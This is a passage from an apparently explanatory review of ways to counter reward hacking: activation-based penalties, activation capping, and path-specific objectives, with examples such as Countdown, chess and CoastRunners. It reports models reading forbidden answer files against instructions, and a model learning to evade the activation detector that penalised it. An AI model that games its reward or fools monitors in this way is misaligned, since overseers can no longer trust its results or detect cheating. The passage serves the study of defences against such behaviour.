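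### A penalty based on the model's activations

With inoculation, the exploit still earns as much reward as before. Another approach is to make the reward distinguish the exploit from intended solutions, using the model's internal activity to detect it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this at the interpretability company Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

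They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on another version of Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used. The prompt gave a range containing the target number and told the model not to read a file that held the exact number. The reward was 1 for a correct answer at the first attempt, 0.9 at the second and a little less for each one after that, so the model could get a higher reward by reading the file.

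The researchers needed a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to cheating. They obtained one from the model's own runs, labelling each action as permitted or prohibited, and another from made-up examples of correct and dishonest solutions to ordinary software tasks. A run's score is its highest value along the chosen direction. They compared it with the other runs on the same puzzle and subtracted the result from the reward:

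$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\frac{M_i - \bar{M}}{\sigma(M)}$$

$M_i$ is the score of run $i$, and $\bar{M}$ and $\sigma(M)$ are the average and standard deviation of scores in its group of 32 runs. The strength $\lambda$ is at most 0.4 and shrinks when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. At full strength, the reward falls from 1 to 0.6 for a run that reads the file and scores one standard deviation above average, and rises from 1 to 1.2 for an honest run that scores half a standard deviation below average.

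With the ordinary reward, the share of runs that read the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. With the real penalties, the model almost stopped reading the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding every run that read the file worked in only one of three attempts.

The training also affected chess puzzles, which the model had not practised and where another forbidden file contained the best move.

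| Training on Countdown | Read the forbidden chess file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Reward with a penalty | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

In every Countdown puzzle the target was the lowest number in the range, and the other way to earn full reward was to notice this. Fel and colleagues count that as an honest solution. A designer who wanted a model that could search for an unknown target might call it an exploit too, and a penalty for reading files would not discourage it.

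Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what counts as cheating and provide examples. The first set of labels required knowing about this particular file, while the software examples required only a general idea of cheating that the model could recognise in a new setting. Wu and Tang, who also reduced reward for answers that looked like shortcuts, went further and took their direction from sentences about everyday life.

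The penalty can also make the detector it relies on less accurate. If training can adjust the activations directly to lower the detector's score, the model can learn to evade the detector. In the Countdown runs that allowed this, the original detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, barely better than guessing, even though the model had stopped reading the file. When the score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly fitted detector reached 97% to 98% in every case, but a developer would have to know when to fit one.

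*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a similar direction only after training. When a model's activations go too far towards hacking, the method caps them at a fixed limit. This significantly reduced exploits with little loss of the model's abilities, but it also relied on examples in which another language model had labelled where the model decided to hack or declined to.

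### Declaring which effects may count

A designer can sometimes say which part of the world an agent should not use as a means, even if she can't list the ways of using it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate interference with it could easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs and the machinery that computes an agent's reward.

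The method computes the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. The agent can still observe the delicate part and respond to it, but it gains nothing by changing it.

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate part.

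| Plan | Actual reward | Reward if the person is assumed to stay on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person into the river, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained on the last column takes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, which is now clear. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked here, but the designer would have needed to think of pushing, while a path-specific objective only requires her to think of the person.

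For the buffer overflow in the 2016 paper, the designer could label the memory that holds the reward code as delicate. The agent's reward would then be computed as if that memory were untouched, so an overflow would bring no benefit, even if nobody knew about the bug.

To do this, the designer needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when effects unfold over several steps, she can't get this model from experiments alone and has to add assumptions or use a simulator.

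Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. When Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate in a simulated recommendation service, the preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended side effects.

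Telling the agent which objects are delicate would have done little to stop the CoastRunners boat from circling in the lagoon. The boat earned points there by hitting targets, as it would have during a race. If OpenAI had declared the targets delicate, the boat would have had no reason to hit any. To separate circling from racing, OpenAI would have had to know that circling was possible, or reward the boat for finishing.
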